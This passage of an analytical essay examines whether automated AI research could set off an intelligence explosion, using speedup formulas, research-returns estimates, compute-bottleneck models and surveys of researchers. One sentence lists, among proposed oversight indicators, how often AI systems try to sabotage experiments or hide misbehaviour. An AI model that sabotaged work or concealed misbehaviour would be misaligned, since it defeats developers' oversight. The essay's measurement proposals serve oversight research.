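| Anthropic's substitution test | no | no | no, too costly |
| Google DeepMind's automation threshold | no | no | no, too costly |

Filling in such a table for the speed thresholds requires knowing more about the company. The coder might double the pace of progress at a laboratory that spends most of its time writing code, but make little difference at one that spends most of its time waiting for results.

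### How much the remaining work holds things up

A simple calculation gives the size of that difference. Suppose AI makes a share *a* of the work instant and the rest takes as long as before. A project that took a year now takes 1 − *a* years, so:

speedup = 1 ÷ (1 − *a*)

Automating 26% of the work makes research 1 ÷ 0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. The speedup is 2 times at 50%, 10 times at 90% (Thorstad's example), and 100 times at 99%. Going from 90% to 99% automates only another 9% of the original work, but it multiplies the speed by ten, as much as the first 90% did. A company could therefore see modest gains for a long time, then very large ones as it automates the last few tasks. It could also get stuck at a tenfold speedup because of a few tasks that seemed minor when people did everything.

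The share must be measured in time. If AI writes 90% of a laboratory's code and coding takes 30% of the time on each project, AI has taken over at most 27% of the work. The formula also assumes that the steps happen one after another. If engineers write the code for one experiment while they wait for another to finish, writing that code instantly may save no time.

The formula also overstates the speedup by assuming that AI work is instant and needs no checking. If AI does 90% of a project ten times as fast as people instead of instantly, the speedup is 1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.09), or about 5.3, rather than 10. If the AI's work is instant but checking it adds 5% of the original project time, the speedup is about 6.7. But the formula also assumes that researchers keep doing the same projects. Once code takes almost no time to write, they may prefer projects that need a lot of it, and gain more than the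 formula implies.

How much AI increases research output also depends on what happens to the people whose work it takes over. Imagine a company with 90 people who write code and 10 who choose experiments, all fully occupied. AI then makes the coding instant. If the 90 coders leave, each project finishes sooner, but the company completes no more projects a year, because the other 10 still choose only as many experiments as before. If the coders start choosing experiments and do it equally well, the company has 100 people on that task instead of 10 and can complete ten times as many projects. If they are half as good at it, they add the equivalent of 45 people to the original 10, and the company can complete 5.5 times as many.

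Anyone who applies the formula to a whole company's output assumes that people can move to the remaining tasks and do them well. That is plausible for reviewing code. It is less plausible for choosing research directions, because even experienced researchers vary widely in their ability to do this. The assumption fails for training runs, because adding people doesn't make them finish sooner.

### Why full automation may not be required

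Taken alone, the formula suggests that the work people still do will eventually hold up all the rest. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the economist Karthik Tadepalli works out when this happens. The model treats AI research as a large set of tasks, each of which contributes something the others can't fully replace. AI can do some of the tasks, and the company assigns its people and chips where they add most.

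Simpler models add all research labour together, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He therefore separates progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, how much work a given amount of computing power produces on those tasks. Efficiency determines how large an AI workforce the company's chips can support.

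Forethought and Tadepalli define "more capable" differently. Forethought applies the term to an AI system that does a familiar task better. Tadepalli calls such a system more efficient, because he treats better work on the same task as equivalent to more work. He calls a system more capable only if it can do new tasks.

A company with 100 researchers shows why it needs both. For simplicity, the example assumes that extra work on one task can't make up for too little work on another. The table gives the company's research output as a multiple of what the 100 people produced alone.

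| | AI labour worth 900 people | AI labour worth 9,900 people |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do 90% of the work | 10 times | 10 times |
| AI can do 99% of the work | 10 times | 100 times |

In the top row, the 100 people concentrate on the remaining tenth of the work, which then has ten times as many people as before. More AI labour doesn't help, because those tasks now limit output. In the left-hand column, people and AI together amount to 1,000 workers, so output can't exceed ten times the original however many tasks the AI learns. Learning more tasks would only spread the same AI effort over more of them.

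A software-driven intelligence explosion does not require full automation, because the human share of the work can keep shrinking without ever reaching zero. If that share falls from 10% to 5%, then to 2.5% and so on, the limit it places on the speedup rises from 10 times to 20, then 40, with no maximum. Research keeps accelerating as long as this limit and the supply of AI labour rise faster than new improvements become harder to find. An explosion therefore depends partly on how quickly the human share is falling, which can be estimated today. According to Tadepalli, another 2026 paper, by Davidson and colleagues, uses a similar model to study the speed of automation, with AI as one sector in an economy-wide feedback loop.

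Tadepalli states the two requirements as ratios, each of which must be greater than 1:

efficiency returns = *g*ₑ ÷ *g*ᵣ

capability returns = *g*ₕ ÷ ((1 − σ) × *g*ᵣ)

Here *g*ₑ is the growth rate of efficiency, *g*ₕ is the rate at which the human share of the work shrinks, and *g*ᵣ is the growth rate of the research effort behind both. The number σ, between 0 and 1, measures how well doing more of one task can make up for doing less of another. For example, a laboratory that is poor at choosing experiments might partly compensate by running more of them.

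Tadepalli's central estimates are that AI efficiency grows by 0.92 a year and research effort by 0.86, both on a logarithmic scale, a ratio of 1.07. Each doubling of cumulative research effort then makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the twofold gain needed to supply the next doubling of effort.

There is no complete public list of research tasks from which to measure the human share. Anthropic's staff have sorted the company's own work into 378 categories and rated how far AI has automated each, but published only totals. Tadepalli instead uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI system completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. He assumes that AI can do every task shorter than some limit and none that is longer. He estimates from the lengths of 96 tasks that METR uses that each doubling of the limit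 removes about 60% of the work left to people. If people were doing half the work, they would do 20% after one doubling, 8% after two and about 3% after three. He counts only the 46% of the horizon's growth that comes from better software, and estimates the capability returns at 3.45.

We should be less confident in that figure than its distance from 1 suggests, because length is only one of the things that make a task hard. OpenAI estimates that its agents succeed at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involve writing the code to run and serve models. Choosing a research direction may take an afternoon, and an AI system that can work alone for a month could still be bad at it. Suppose this kind of judgement is 2% of the work and AI never acquires it. The human share then can't fall below 2%, and if nothing can substitute for the judgement, research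 can't become more than 50 times as fast. A fiftyfold speedup would still fit ten years of research into about ten weeks, so a project with plenty of AI labour and fast enough experiments might cause an intelligence explosion, though progress would eventually slow as ideas became harder to find.

The result is also sensitive to σ. Tadepalli sets it at 0.61, a value Epoch AI uses in a model of AI's effects on the economy. With 90% of the work automated, the remaining human work limits output to 10 times its original level if σ is 0, and to about 366 times if σ is 0.61. Researchers have little direct evidence about which value suits AI research.

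To allow for such doubts, Tadepalli drew the inputs at random 200,000 times from ranges that span the published estimates. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws. In 37% only capability grew fast enough, in 7% only efficiency did, and in the other 7% neither did. He warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose. He is more confident that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, because it gave the lower ratio in 80% of the draws. The model also leaves out the computing power that experiments and training need, so a shortage of chips could prevent an explosion even if both conditions held.

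### What AI researchers expect

AI researchers also disagree about whether AI can learn the remaining tasks. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, finding them through publications, conference workshops and personal recommendations. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits.

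Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could improve themselves recursively. Seventeen described much the same path, in which AI first becomes very good at coding, then does parts of research under human direction, and finally runs the whole research cycle.

Participants disagreed about how hard the last step would be. Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path of gradual improvement, while academics more often expected major obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome. Fifteen participants, including both optimists and sceptics, distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having the ideas to be harder. Two said that AI can already produce ideas in bulk but lacks a way to tell the good ones from the bad. One doctoral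 student pointed out that nobody can reliably recognise a field-changing idea in advance, which makes it hard to train a system to do so. A company researcher thought the crucial point would come when a model could judge its own answers, since human time would then stop being a constraint.

Computing power comes up as a possible limit in eleven of the interviews, and data in five. Tadepalli's conditions don't cover data, and the only computing power they cover is the chips that run the AI workers.

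The split between companies and universities is hard to use as evidence for either side. Company researchers have watched models overcome one supposed obstacle after another, often before the public knew. But companies also need to impress investors, and they attract people who already believe in rapid progress. Academics told the interviewers that academic culture rewards criticism, and that discussing an intelligence explosion may make someone look like a crackpot.

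The interviews are good evidence of where informed people see the difficulty, but they don't reliably show how many researchers hold each view. The interviewers invited 182 people, and those who accepted may have been the ones who took the subject most seriously. A single author devised the categories for the answers, and the team used Claude to assign participants to positions in some of the comparisons. The broad definition of ASARA also makes agreement easier, because a participant could accept that AI would contribute to research without accepting that it could replace researchers.

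### Measuring how much of the work AI does

Outsiders may find it hard to follow the change as it happens. Seventeen of the participants expected companies to increasingly keep their best research systems for internal or government use, in which case outsiders would learn less from public models about what AI can do. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 indicators that companies, governments and independent groups could track.

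Test scores are the easiest evidence to collect. The existing tests mostly cover software engineering, so they measure how well AI codes but give little evidence of whether it can choose a project. Questions may also leak into training data, and models soon reach the top score. Chan and colleagues suggest a more informative experiment, which compares people alone, AI alone, and people working with AI on the same research tasks. People are still contributing if the mixed teams do better than AI alone, and probably aren't if AI does just as well, at least on those tasks. Such experiments are expensive because they need skilled people and tasks that suit every team.

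Other indicators come from inside the laboratory. Software could record how researchers divide their time. As a company went from using AI as a coder to using it as a project runner, its staff would spend less time writing code and running experiments, and more time choosing questions and checking results. Surveys could measure how much AI influences important decisions, such as which research to prioritise or when to start a large training run. A list of actions AI systems may take without human approval would show where the company no longer relies on people.

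Chan and colleagues also propose tracking the number of researchers, the share of spending that goes on computing power, and how the company divides its chips among different uses. These figures are fairly easy to obtain but hard to interpret. A falling headcount might mean that AI has replaced researchers, but a company whose researchers have become more productive might hire more of them. Spending on computing power rises whenever a company builds a larger model, whether people or AI designed it. If the company moved chips towards running AI systems internally, that would be better evidence that AI is doing more of the work.

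One indicator of results is how much less computing power developers need each year to reach the same performance. This is close to the quantity that matters most in Tadepalli's model. He calculates that knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model, while knowing all five other inputs would remove 24%. Published estimates of the rate differ by a factor of ten.

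Several of the remaining indicators concern oversight, such as how often AI-written work still contains defects after human review, and how often AI systems try to sabotage experiments or hide misbehaviour. Chan and colleagues recommend reading the indicators together. For example, if AI took part in more of the important decisions while defects in its work became more common, that would be more worrying than either change alone.

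Companies have commercial reasons to keep some of these figures private. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report the sensitive ones confidentially to governments, with perhaps only industry-wide totals published. OpenAI argues that the law should require AI laboratories to track and publish indicators of recursive self-improvement.

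## Whether better AI can outrun diminishing returns to research

Growth models of AI research relate two quantities that researchers might measure, the effort each improvement takes and the effort AI can supply, without describing the next AI system. Bostrom's ratio of optimisation power to recalcitrance, from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, has much the same form. Even if recalcitrance rises, as Thorstad argues, so that each improvement takes more effort than the last, progress can accelerate if research effort grows fast enough to compensate. Recent models express this balance as a single number, *r*.

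### How *r* sets the pace

The returns to research effort, *r*, is how many times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Software efficiency doubles when developers can get the same performance from half the computing power. Write *A* for software efficiency and *Q* for all the research effort so far. Then:

*A* ∝ *Q*^*r*

To double *A*, researchers must multiply *Q* by 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much new effort as the one before. Now suppose that AI systems do all the research and the company's stock of chips stays the same. Once efficiency has doubled, the chips can run twice as many automated researchers, who get through a given amount of work in half the time. Therefore:

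length of each doubling ÷ length of the one before = 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

Eth and Davidson of Forethought illustrate this with AI systems that each write one research paper a month. One system's first two papers double efficiency, which doubles the number of systems. If the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes 18, two systems need three months for the second and four systems need 4.5 months for the third, so progress slows down even though the workforce keeps doubling. If the second doubling instead takes three papers and the third takes 4.5, the first three doublings last 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months. If this pattern continues, all the doublings together take eight months, by which time efficiency in the model is infinite.

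| *r* | Effort for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (a 1,024-fold gain) if the first takes a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 2 times | 85 years |
| 0.7 | 2.69 times | 1.35 times | 4.5 years |
| 1 | 2 times | the same | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 1.78 times | 0.89 times | 6.3 months |
| 1.9 | 1.44 times | 0.72 times | 3.4 months |
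| 3 | 1.26 times | 0.63 times | 2.7 months |

Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below 1, but slowing progress can still be very fast. Eth and Davidson thought that the first doubling of software efficiency after full automation might take only a month or two, down from about six months in 2025. If the first doubling took one month and *r* were 0.7, five doublings would take about ten months, compared with two and a half years at the 2025 pace. An *r* somewhat below 1 could therefore still allow a short intelligence explosion that then fades.

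Even if *r* is above 1, progress would not keep accelerating forever, because *r* must fall to zero as software approaches the physical limit of what a fixed stock of chips can do. Ord adds that infinite growth in a finite time would also require the generation time to shrink rapidly towards zero.

### What past research suggests

Researchers can estimate *r* before full automation from research people have already done. If efficiency and effort both grow exponentially, *r* is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Eth and Davidson give a rough example for algorithms of all kinds. The median family of algorithms became about 28% more efficient a year on large problems, while programming jobs and computer science degrees in the United States grew by about 7% a year. The ratio is 4, though they warn that the assumptions behind it are questionable.

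Better data exist for particular fields. Epoch AI compared gains in efficiency with the number of researchers and estimated an *r* of 1.4 for image recognition, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a way of finding the best plan under constraints), 1.6 for how efficiently reinforcement learning uses data, and 3.5 for programs that work out whether a logical formula can be true.

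Eth and Davidson thought such figures left out much, including better post-training and entirely new capabilities. Allowing for these raised their best guess to between 1 and 4. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had a growing supply of chips for experiments, which researchers in a software-driven intelligence explosion would lack. At 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and at 2 it takes 0.71 times as long. These adjustments rest largely on judgement and are big enough to move an estimate from one side of 1 to the other.

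Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, made new estimates of *r* for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They measured research effort by the number of papers published in each field, compared it with existing estimates of software progress, and found the values of *r* that fitted best. The central values range from 1.2 to 1.9. Language models have the highest central value and the only 90% interval entirely above 1 (1.07 to 3.21). The other two intervals, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, include 1.

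Ho and Whitfill don't put much trust in these numbers. Counting papers on language leaves out ideas from other fields. For instance, many language models use residual connections, which let information skip layers of a network and owe a lot to work on computer vision. Ho and Whitfill also had only an average rate of software progress, so they had to assume it was steady.

They therefore tried a second measure of effort, based on OpenAI's staff and its spending on computing power after 2022. On a logarithmic scale, spending grew by about 1.3 a year and staff by 0.85. If computing power counts for two-thirds of research effort, roughly its share of the budget, total effort grew by about 1.15 a year. Software efficiency grew by about 1.1 a year, which gives an *r* of about 0.96, close to the 1.07 in Tadepalli's model. But OpenAI also draws on academic research, where effort has probably grown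 more slowly. If total relevant effort had grown by only 0.8 a year, the same efficiency growth would give an *r* of about 1.4.

These estimates also come from a period when researchers and chips increased together. In the simplest model that separates them, a growing automated workforce with a fixed stock of chips gets only a third of the returns, which is the researchers' share. Ho and Whitfill calculate that all their estimates then fall below 1, even the one for language models, which drops from 1.9 to 0.63. This is a serious possibility and not a firm result, because it is still uncertain how far extra researchers can make up for missing experiments.

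Another difficulty is that the estimates measure how efficiently AI systems can be trained, while the number of automated researchers depends on how efficiently they can be run. More efficient training improves a company's systems but doesn't increase how many it can run. Chan and colleagues assume that the improvement is worth a proportional increase in numbers, but call this assumption potentially questionable. If Tadepalli is right that numbers can't make up for ability, better systems are worth more than this and the true *r* is higher.

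### From *r* to a tenfold speedup

Chan and colleagues also calculate how quickly progress would accelerate after full automation if *r* stayed at the levels that Ho and Whitfill got from counting papers. They leave out any limits from computing power and data. Their model is one that economists often use for innovation:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1 − β) × *E*^λ

Here *E* is current research effort, λ measures how much faster discoveries come when more researchers work at once, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* also splits *r* into λ and β. Under full automation, *E* grows in proportion to *A*, so the growth rate of *A* is proportional to *A*^(λ − β). This rate rises if λ is greater than β, which is the same as *r* (λ ÷ β) being greater than 1.

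Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling of software efficiency takes 2^(1.01 − 1.40) = 0.76 times as long as the last. Chan and colleagues start from a recent estimate that efficiency doubles every 4.5 months. Nine doublings would then take about 17 months, after which progress would be more than ten times as fast as today.

The result depends on λ as well as on *r*. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes discoveries come 2.6 times as fast. Ho and Whitfill consider values above 1 unrealistic, and hope only that the ratio of λ to β is more reliable than either number. With the same ratio but a λ of 1, which the simpler formula for doubling times assumes, each doubling takes 0.82 times as long as the last and the tenfold speedup arrives after about 23 months. If parallel researchers duplicate one another's work, λ is lower and the speedup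 takes longer still. On the other hand, Chan and colleagues assume that the first doubling happens at today's pace, and millions of automated researchers would probably shorten it.

The amount of improvement needed also depends on λ. With Chan and colleagues' values, software has to become about 370 times as efficient before progress is ten times as fast. With a λ of 1, it has to become about 3,900 times as efficient, without *r* falling along the way.

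### Whether the loop can sustain itself today

Ramez Naam, a technology writer who foresaw the rise of solar power, is much more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that the loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself, let alone run away. He expects AI to improve very quickly compared with almost any other technology, but he sees no runaway acceleration so far. He admits that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. He also argues that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources, so companies may need better AI just to avoid slowing down.

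Naam measures the loop with a model from Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They ask when AI could keep accelerating its own progress without any growth in outside inputs, such as human labour and training compute. A software-driven intelligence explosion requires at least this much. The strength of the loop is the product of three numbers:

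strength = *r* × (research effort gained per unit of capability) × (capability gained per unit of software efficiency)

The acceleration sustains itself if the product is greater than 1. Under full automation, if research effort grows in proportion to software efficiency, the last two numbers multiply to 1, so the condition is that *r* is greater than 1.

Cunningham and colleagues take *r* to be 1, because software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. This also explains why Naam worries that progress will slow. If companies stopped adding staff and chips, AI would have to triple the effective research effort every year just to keep progress at its current pace.

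They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts the results of many AI tests on one scale. Past models suggest that scoring one point more takes about 15% more training compute, or software that is about 15% more efficient. If *r* is 1, making the software that much more efficient takes about 15% more research effort. So for the loop to sustain itself, a model that scores one point more than its predecessor has to add at least 15% to the company's research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7.

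Cunningham and colleagues measure AI's contribution from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet together with its coding agent. Studies at that time had found no clear benefit to engineers from using AI. By 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive, and Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. At that rate, the loop has a strength of about 0.56 and would need to be 1.8 times as strong to outrun diminishing returns, a much smaller gap than Naam's.

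The fourfold figure is probably too high, however. Staff may overestimate how much AI helps them, and making them four times as productive less than quadruples research effort, because research effort also includes computing power. If staff make up a third of research effort, as Ho and Whitfill's figures suggest, a fourfold gain in their productivity might multiply research effort by only the cube root of four, about 1.6. The table shows how such changes affect the result.

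| Assumptions | Strength of the loop | How much stronger it would need to be |
|---|---|---|
| Research effort has quadrupled; *r* is 1 | 0.56 | 1.8 times |
| Staff are four times as productive and make up a third of effort; *r* is 1 | 0.19 | 5.3 times |
| Staff are twice as productive and make up a third of effort; *r* is 1 | 0.09 | 11 times |
| Research effort has quadrupled; *r* is 2.1 | 1.18 | already strong enough |

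The twofold gain is the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers. Discounting the gains in this way produces a gap about as large as Naam's. If software progress is estimated at tenfold a year instead of threefold, *r* is 2.1. Published estimates are therefore consistent with either a loop far too weak to sustain itself or one that already does.

The averages may also hide a rise in the gain per point. If productivity had doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the recent gain would be 19% per point, already above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain is rising, because going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. But research effort may also be growing faster than before. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown a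 hundredfold in six months. If total effort is now more than tripling each year and software progress has not sped up to match, *r* is below 1.

In a note for METR (2026), Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, two of the paper's authors, call their calibration "very loose". They are least certain about how much a more capable model speeds up algorithmic progress. They discuss several reasons why an acceleration might fade, but find no overwhelming evidence for any of them, and conclude that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

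Chan and colleagues cite the same model and agree that AI has not yet raised productivity enough to trigger an intelligence explosion, though they think newer systems are probably getting close. Their estimate differs from Naam's mainly because it covers a later stage. Naam's describes the present, when people still do much of the work and a better AI model adds only modestly to research effort. Chan and colleagues' tenfold speedup begins after full automation, at which point they assume every doubling of software efficiency doubles the research workforce.

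Both could therefore be right. Naam's pessimism would still apply after full automation only if something other than human labour held research back, such as a shortage of compute for experiments. If automated researchers supplied only a third of research effort and chips supplied the rest, the loop's strength would be *r* ÷ 3, so *r* would have to be above 3 for the strength to be above 1.

AI effort may also run into diminishing returns sooner than human effort. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train as quickly as possible. The agents found some cheap improvements but made little progress after the first few thousand dollars, while human contributors could get each further 1% improvement for about $2,500 of labour. Estimates of *r* based on human research apply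 to automated researchers only if they can also make the harder improvements, which these agents did not manage. But the agents' results come from a single run on one small task.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) also arrives at a threshold of 1, for the gain in research productivity from better AI divided by the rate at which research gets harder. The pace of progress is poor evidence of whether the self-improvement loop has crossed this threshold. Heavy spending can make progress fast while the loop is still below the threshold, and a loop that has only just crossed it looks at first like ordinary progress. The lack of visible acceleration that Naam points to is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, as is the rapid progress that impresses his opponents.

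Measuring one company at a time can also mislead, because companies learn from each other. Suppose that the loop inside each of two companies has a strength of 0.7, too weak to sustain an acceleration alone, and that each gains another 0.4 from the other's improvements. Their combined loop then has a strength of 1.1, which is enough to sustain one.

### Whether a new design would change *r*

*r* is useful to defenders of the argument because they can calculate it without knowing the next architecture. But each estimate comes from particular methods over a particular period, and methods improve at very different rates. Eth and Davidson cite a survey of algorithms in which close to half of the families hardly improved over several decades on large problems, while about a quarter doubled in efficiency in less than a year on average. If researchers moved to a very different kind of AI, its *r*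 could be much higher or lower than that of current language models.

Existing estimates average over some changes in design. Epoch AI's figures for the efficiency of language models cover 2012 to 2023, a period that includes the appearance of the transformer in 2017. Extrapolating *r* therefore assumes that new designs will keep helping about as much as they have for the effort spent. But an average rate doesn't show how much of the progress came from a few rare ideas rather than routine work. If most of it came from rare ideas, automated researchers that were good only at routine work would face a lower *r* than the historical one.

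A single approach to AI can also be improved only so far. In Burtsev's main example, research gets harder as AI nears that limit. If better AI keeps helping research by the same amount, a loop that starts at twice the threshold falls below it halfway to the limit. A new architecture might restart the acceleration by moving the limit further away or by increasing how much AI helps research.

Cunningham and colleagues call a temporary acceleration of this kind a growth spurt and show that it can also happen when AI improves only part of the process. For example, if the low-level code that runs a network already gets half of the maximum speed out of the chips, AI can at most double the code's efficiency. Further progress then has to come from something else, perhaps an architecture that is much harder to test.

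The 370-fold gain in Chan and colleagues' calculation would have a precedent. Cunningham and colleagues report that the computing power needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. But companies' chip supplies grew rapidly throughout that time, and much of their progress on algorithms may have depended on that growth. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that pretraining algorithms improved about 1.5-fold a year for small training runs and 2.5-fold for the largest.

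The usual model makes capability the product of software efficiency *A* and training compute *T*. Cunningham and colleagues compare it with an extreme alternative:

usual model: capability = *A* × *T*

alternative: capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

If *A* and *T* are both 100, capability is 10,000 in either model. If researchers then double *A* without getting more chips, capability doubles to 20,000 in the usual model but stays at 10,000 in the alternative until *T* grows as well. If the alternative model is right, an *r* measured while computing power was growing would greatly overstate what automated researchers could achieve with a fixed stock of chips.

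However, the pattern may have arisen because companies developed algorithms for large training runs, knowing they would soon have the chips for them. Researchers who expected no more chips would look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Eth and Davidson suggest that automated researchers might even design AI systems explicitly instead of training them. We can't estimate *r* for such methods from today's data, because hardly anyone has yet had a reason to develop them.

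Ho and Whitfill propose experiments that would help answer this question. A company could give its research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much each team improves the software. It could also test whether algorithms that do well in small training runs still do well in large ones. Only a few companies have enough chips to run that test at the scale of a frontier model.

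## Limits set by experiments, training time and parallel work

Even with a reliable value of *r*, a forecaster would not know how fast automated research could go. The automated researchers would need chips for their experiments, they would have to wait for training runs, and they could divide only some of the work among themselves. How much each of these limits would slow them depends on how companies develop AI, so a forecaster needs to know that even when treating the AI system as a black box.

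### Many researchers, few chips

Suppose a company has 100 researchers and enough chips to test 100 ideas a month. AI gives it 10,000 equally good researchers but no more chips. If every improvement needs its own test, the company still runs 100 tests a month and gains very little. But the extra researchers might predict which ideas will fail, design smaller tests and learn more from each result, so the company could make far more progress with the same chips.

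Economists describe the difference with the elasticity of substitution, σ. In Tadepalli's model σ compared research tasks with one another, but here it compares research labour (*L*) with experiment compute (*K*). If the two have equal weight, a standard formula is:

research effort = (½*K*^((σ − 1)/σ) + ½*L*^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

When σ is 1, this becomes the square root of *K* × *L*, and when σ is 0, it becomes the smaller of *K* and *L*. The table shows how much research effort grows if the company adds researchers and keeps experiment compute fixed.

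| σ | 10 times the researchers | 100 times | 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no gain | no gain | no gain |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 1.98 times | just under 2 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | 100 times |
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | 35 times | about 3,200 times |

If σ is below 1, labour and compute are complements, and a shortage of chips puts a ceiling on research effort. If σ is above 1, they are substitutes and there is no ceiling. With a σ of 0.5 the ceiling is twice the original effort, but with a σ of 0.9 it is 512 times, although a company would need an enormous number of researchers to get near it. Showing that labour and compute are complements is therefore not enough to rule out an intelligence explosion.

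Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out when software progress would become explosive on a fixed stock of chips. If σ is above 1, *r* must exceed 1, which is the usual condition. If σ is exactly 1, *r* is first scaled by labour's share of research effort in this condition. If σ is below 1, progress becomes explosive only if improvements get easier to find as software advances. If they did get easier, a fixed team of people could have set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

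They then estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to prices between 2014 and 2024. Their 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, give a σ of 2.58. In their model, this means that when researchers' pay doubles relative to the price of computing, a company uses about six times (2^σ) as much computing power per employee, so computing and researchers are strong substitutes.

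Whitfill and Wu also tried a version in which useful experiments have to grow with frontier models. It counts how many experiments near the size of a frontier training run a company could afford, rather than measuring raw computing power. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. Negative values have no meaning in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

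The two versions disagree because one uses the price of a calculation and the other uses the price of a near-frontier experiment. Over the decade, the companies spent a growing share of their budgets on computing. Each calculation was getting much cheaper relative to pay, so by the first measure they seemed to be replacing labour with a cheaper input. But frontier models grew so quickly that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than pay. A company that spends a growing share of its budget on something that is getting more expensive probably can't do without it.

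Neither estimate is strong evidence. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute at all four companies, a ratio The Information had reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fits badly with Denain and Wu's finding that final training runs take up only a minority of such spending. It also keeps the number of frontier experiments constant, and Whitfill and Wu admit that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate uses better data, but if that version of the calculation were right, adding training compute should not have changed the answer. Calculating compute prices differently also reduced the first estimate from above 1 to 0.89.

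Defenders of a software-driven explosion have two main replies, and both would matter most if σ is low. One is that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. If a test a thousandth the size of a frontier run were just as informative, a company could run a thousand tests with the same compute. Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed advantage of this kind doesn't change whether progress runs away. For progress to run away, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating, so that ever smaller tests were enough. But an explosion that only compresses years of progress into months might not need this continual improvement. With a thousand times as many researchers and a thousand times as many useful tests, research effort would be a thousand times as large even if σ were zero. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed. Developers can already extrapolate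 from very small runs, but such runs may be a poor guide to what works at ever larger scales.

The other reply is that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If each doubling of software efficiency doubled both the number of AI researchers and the number of experiments, research effort would double whatever σ was, and the outcome would again depend on whether *r* exceeds 1. Whitfill and Wu's second version excludes this possibility because a company that finds a better algorithm also uses it to train a stronger frontier model, so a test that has to keep up with the frontier needs as many chips as before. The dispute is over whether a useful test has to match the current frontier or only some fixed level of performance. The answer probably varies with the kind of research. A few minutes of timing can show that training code runs faster, but a new architecture may show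 its advantage only in a very large run.

Cunningham and colleagues treat running AI researchers, testing ideas and training new models as separate uses of computing power, any of which could hold back the others. If AI researchers came to need less computing power, a company could also run the same number on fewer chips and use the rest for experiments. But if AI researchers and experiments started with equal shares of the chips, this could at most double the number of experiments.

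Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to measure σ directly. Ho and Whitfill proposed a trial that assigns compute budgets at random, and a laboratory could extend it by also varying the number of AI agents. The laboratory could also use its own records to find, for each generation of models, the smallest test that was enough to predict whether a change would help in the final run. If that test was shrinking as a fraction of the final run, extrapolation would be improving. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI workers. Those figures would replace the ratio that Whitfill and Wu had to assume.

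### Waiting for the next model

The usual growth equations treat progress as continuous, as if every improvement sped up research immediately. Ord compares this with the howl of feedback between a microphone and a speaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel from the speaker to the microphone, so the volume rises in steps too short for most listeners to notice, whereas a step in AI research can last months.

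Suppose each generation always takes three months. The table compares two patterns, both starting from a capability of 1. In the first, capability doubles every generation. In the second, each generation's gain is the square of the current capability, as in Bostrom's equation d*I*/d*t* = *I*². If progress were continuous and three months were the unit of time, capability under that equation would become infinite after three months.

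| Time | Each generation doubles capability | Each generation adds the square of capability |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2 | 2 |
| 6 months | 4 | 6 |
| 9 months | 8 | 42 |
| 12 months | 16 | 1,806 |
| 15 months | 32 | about 3.3 million |

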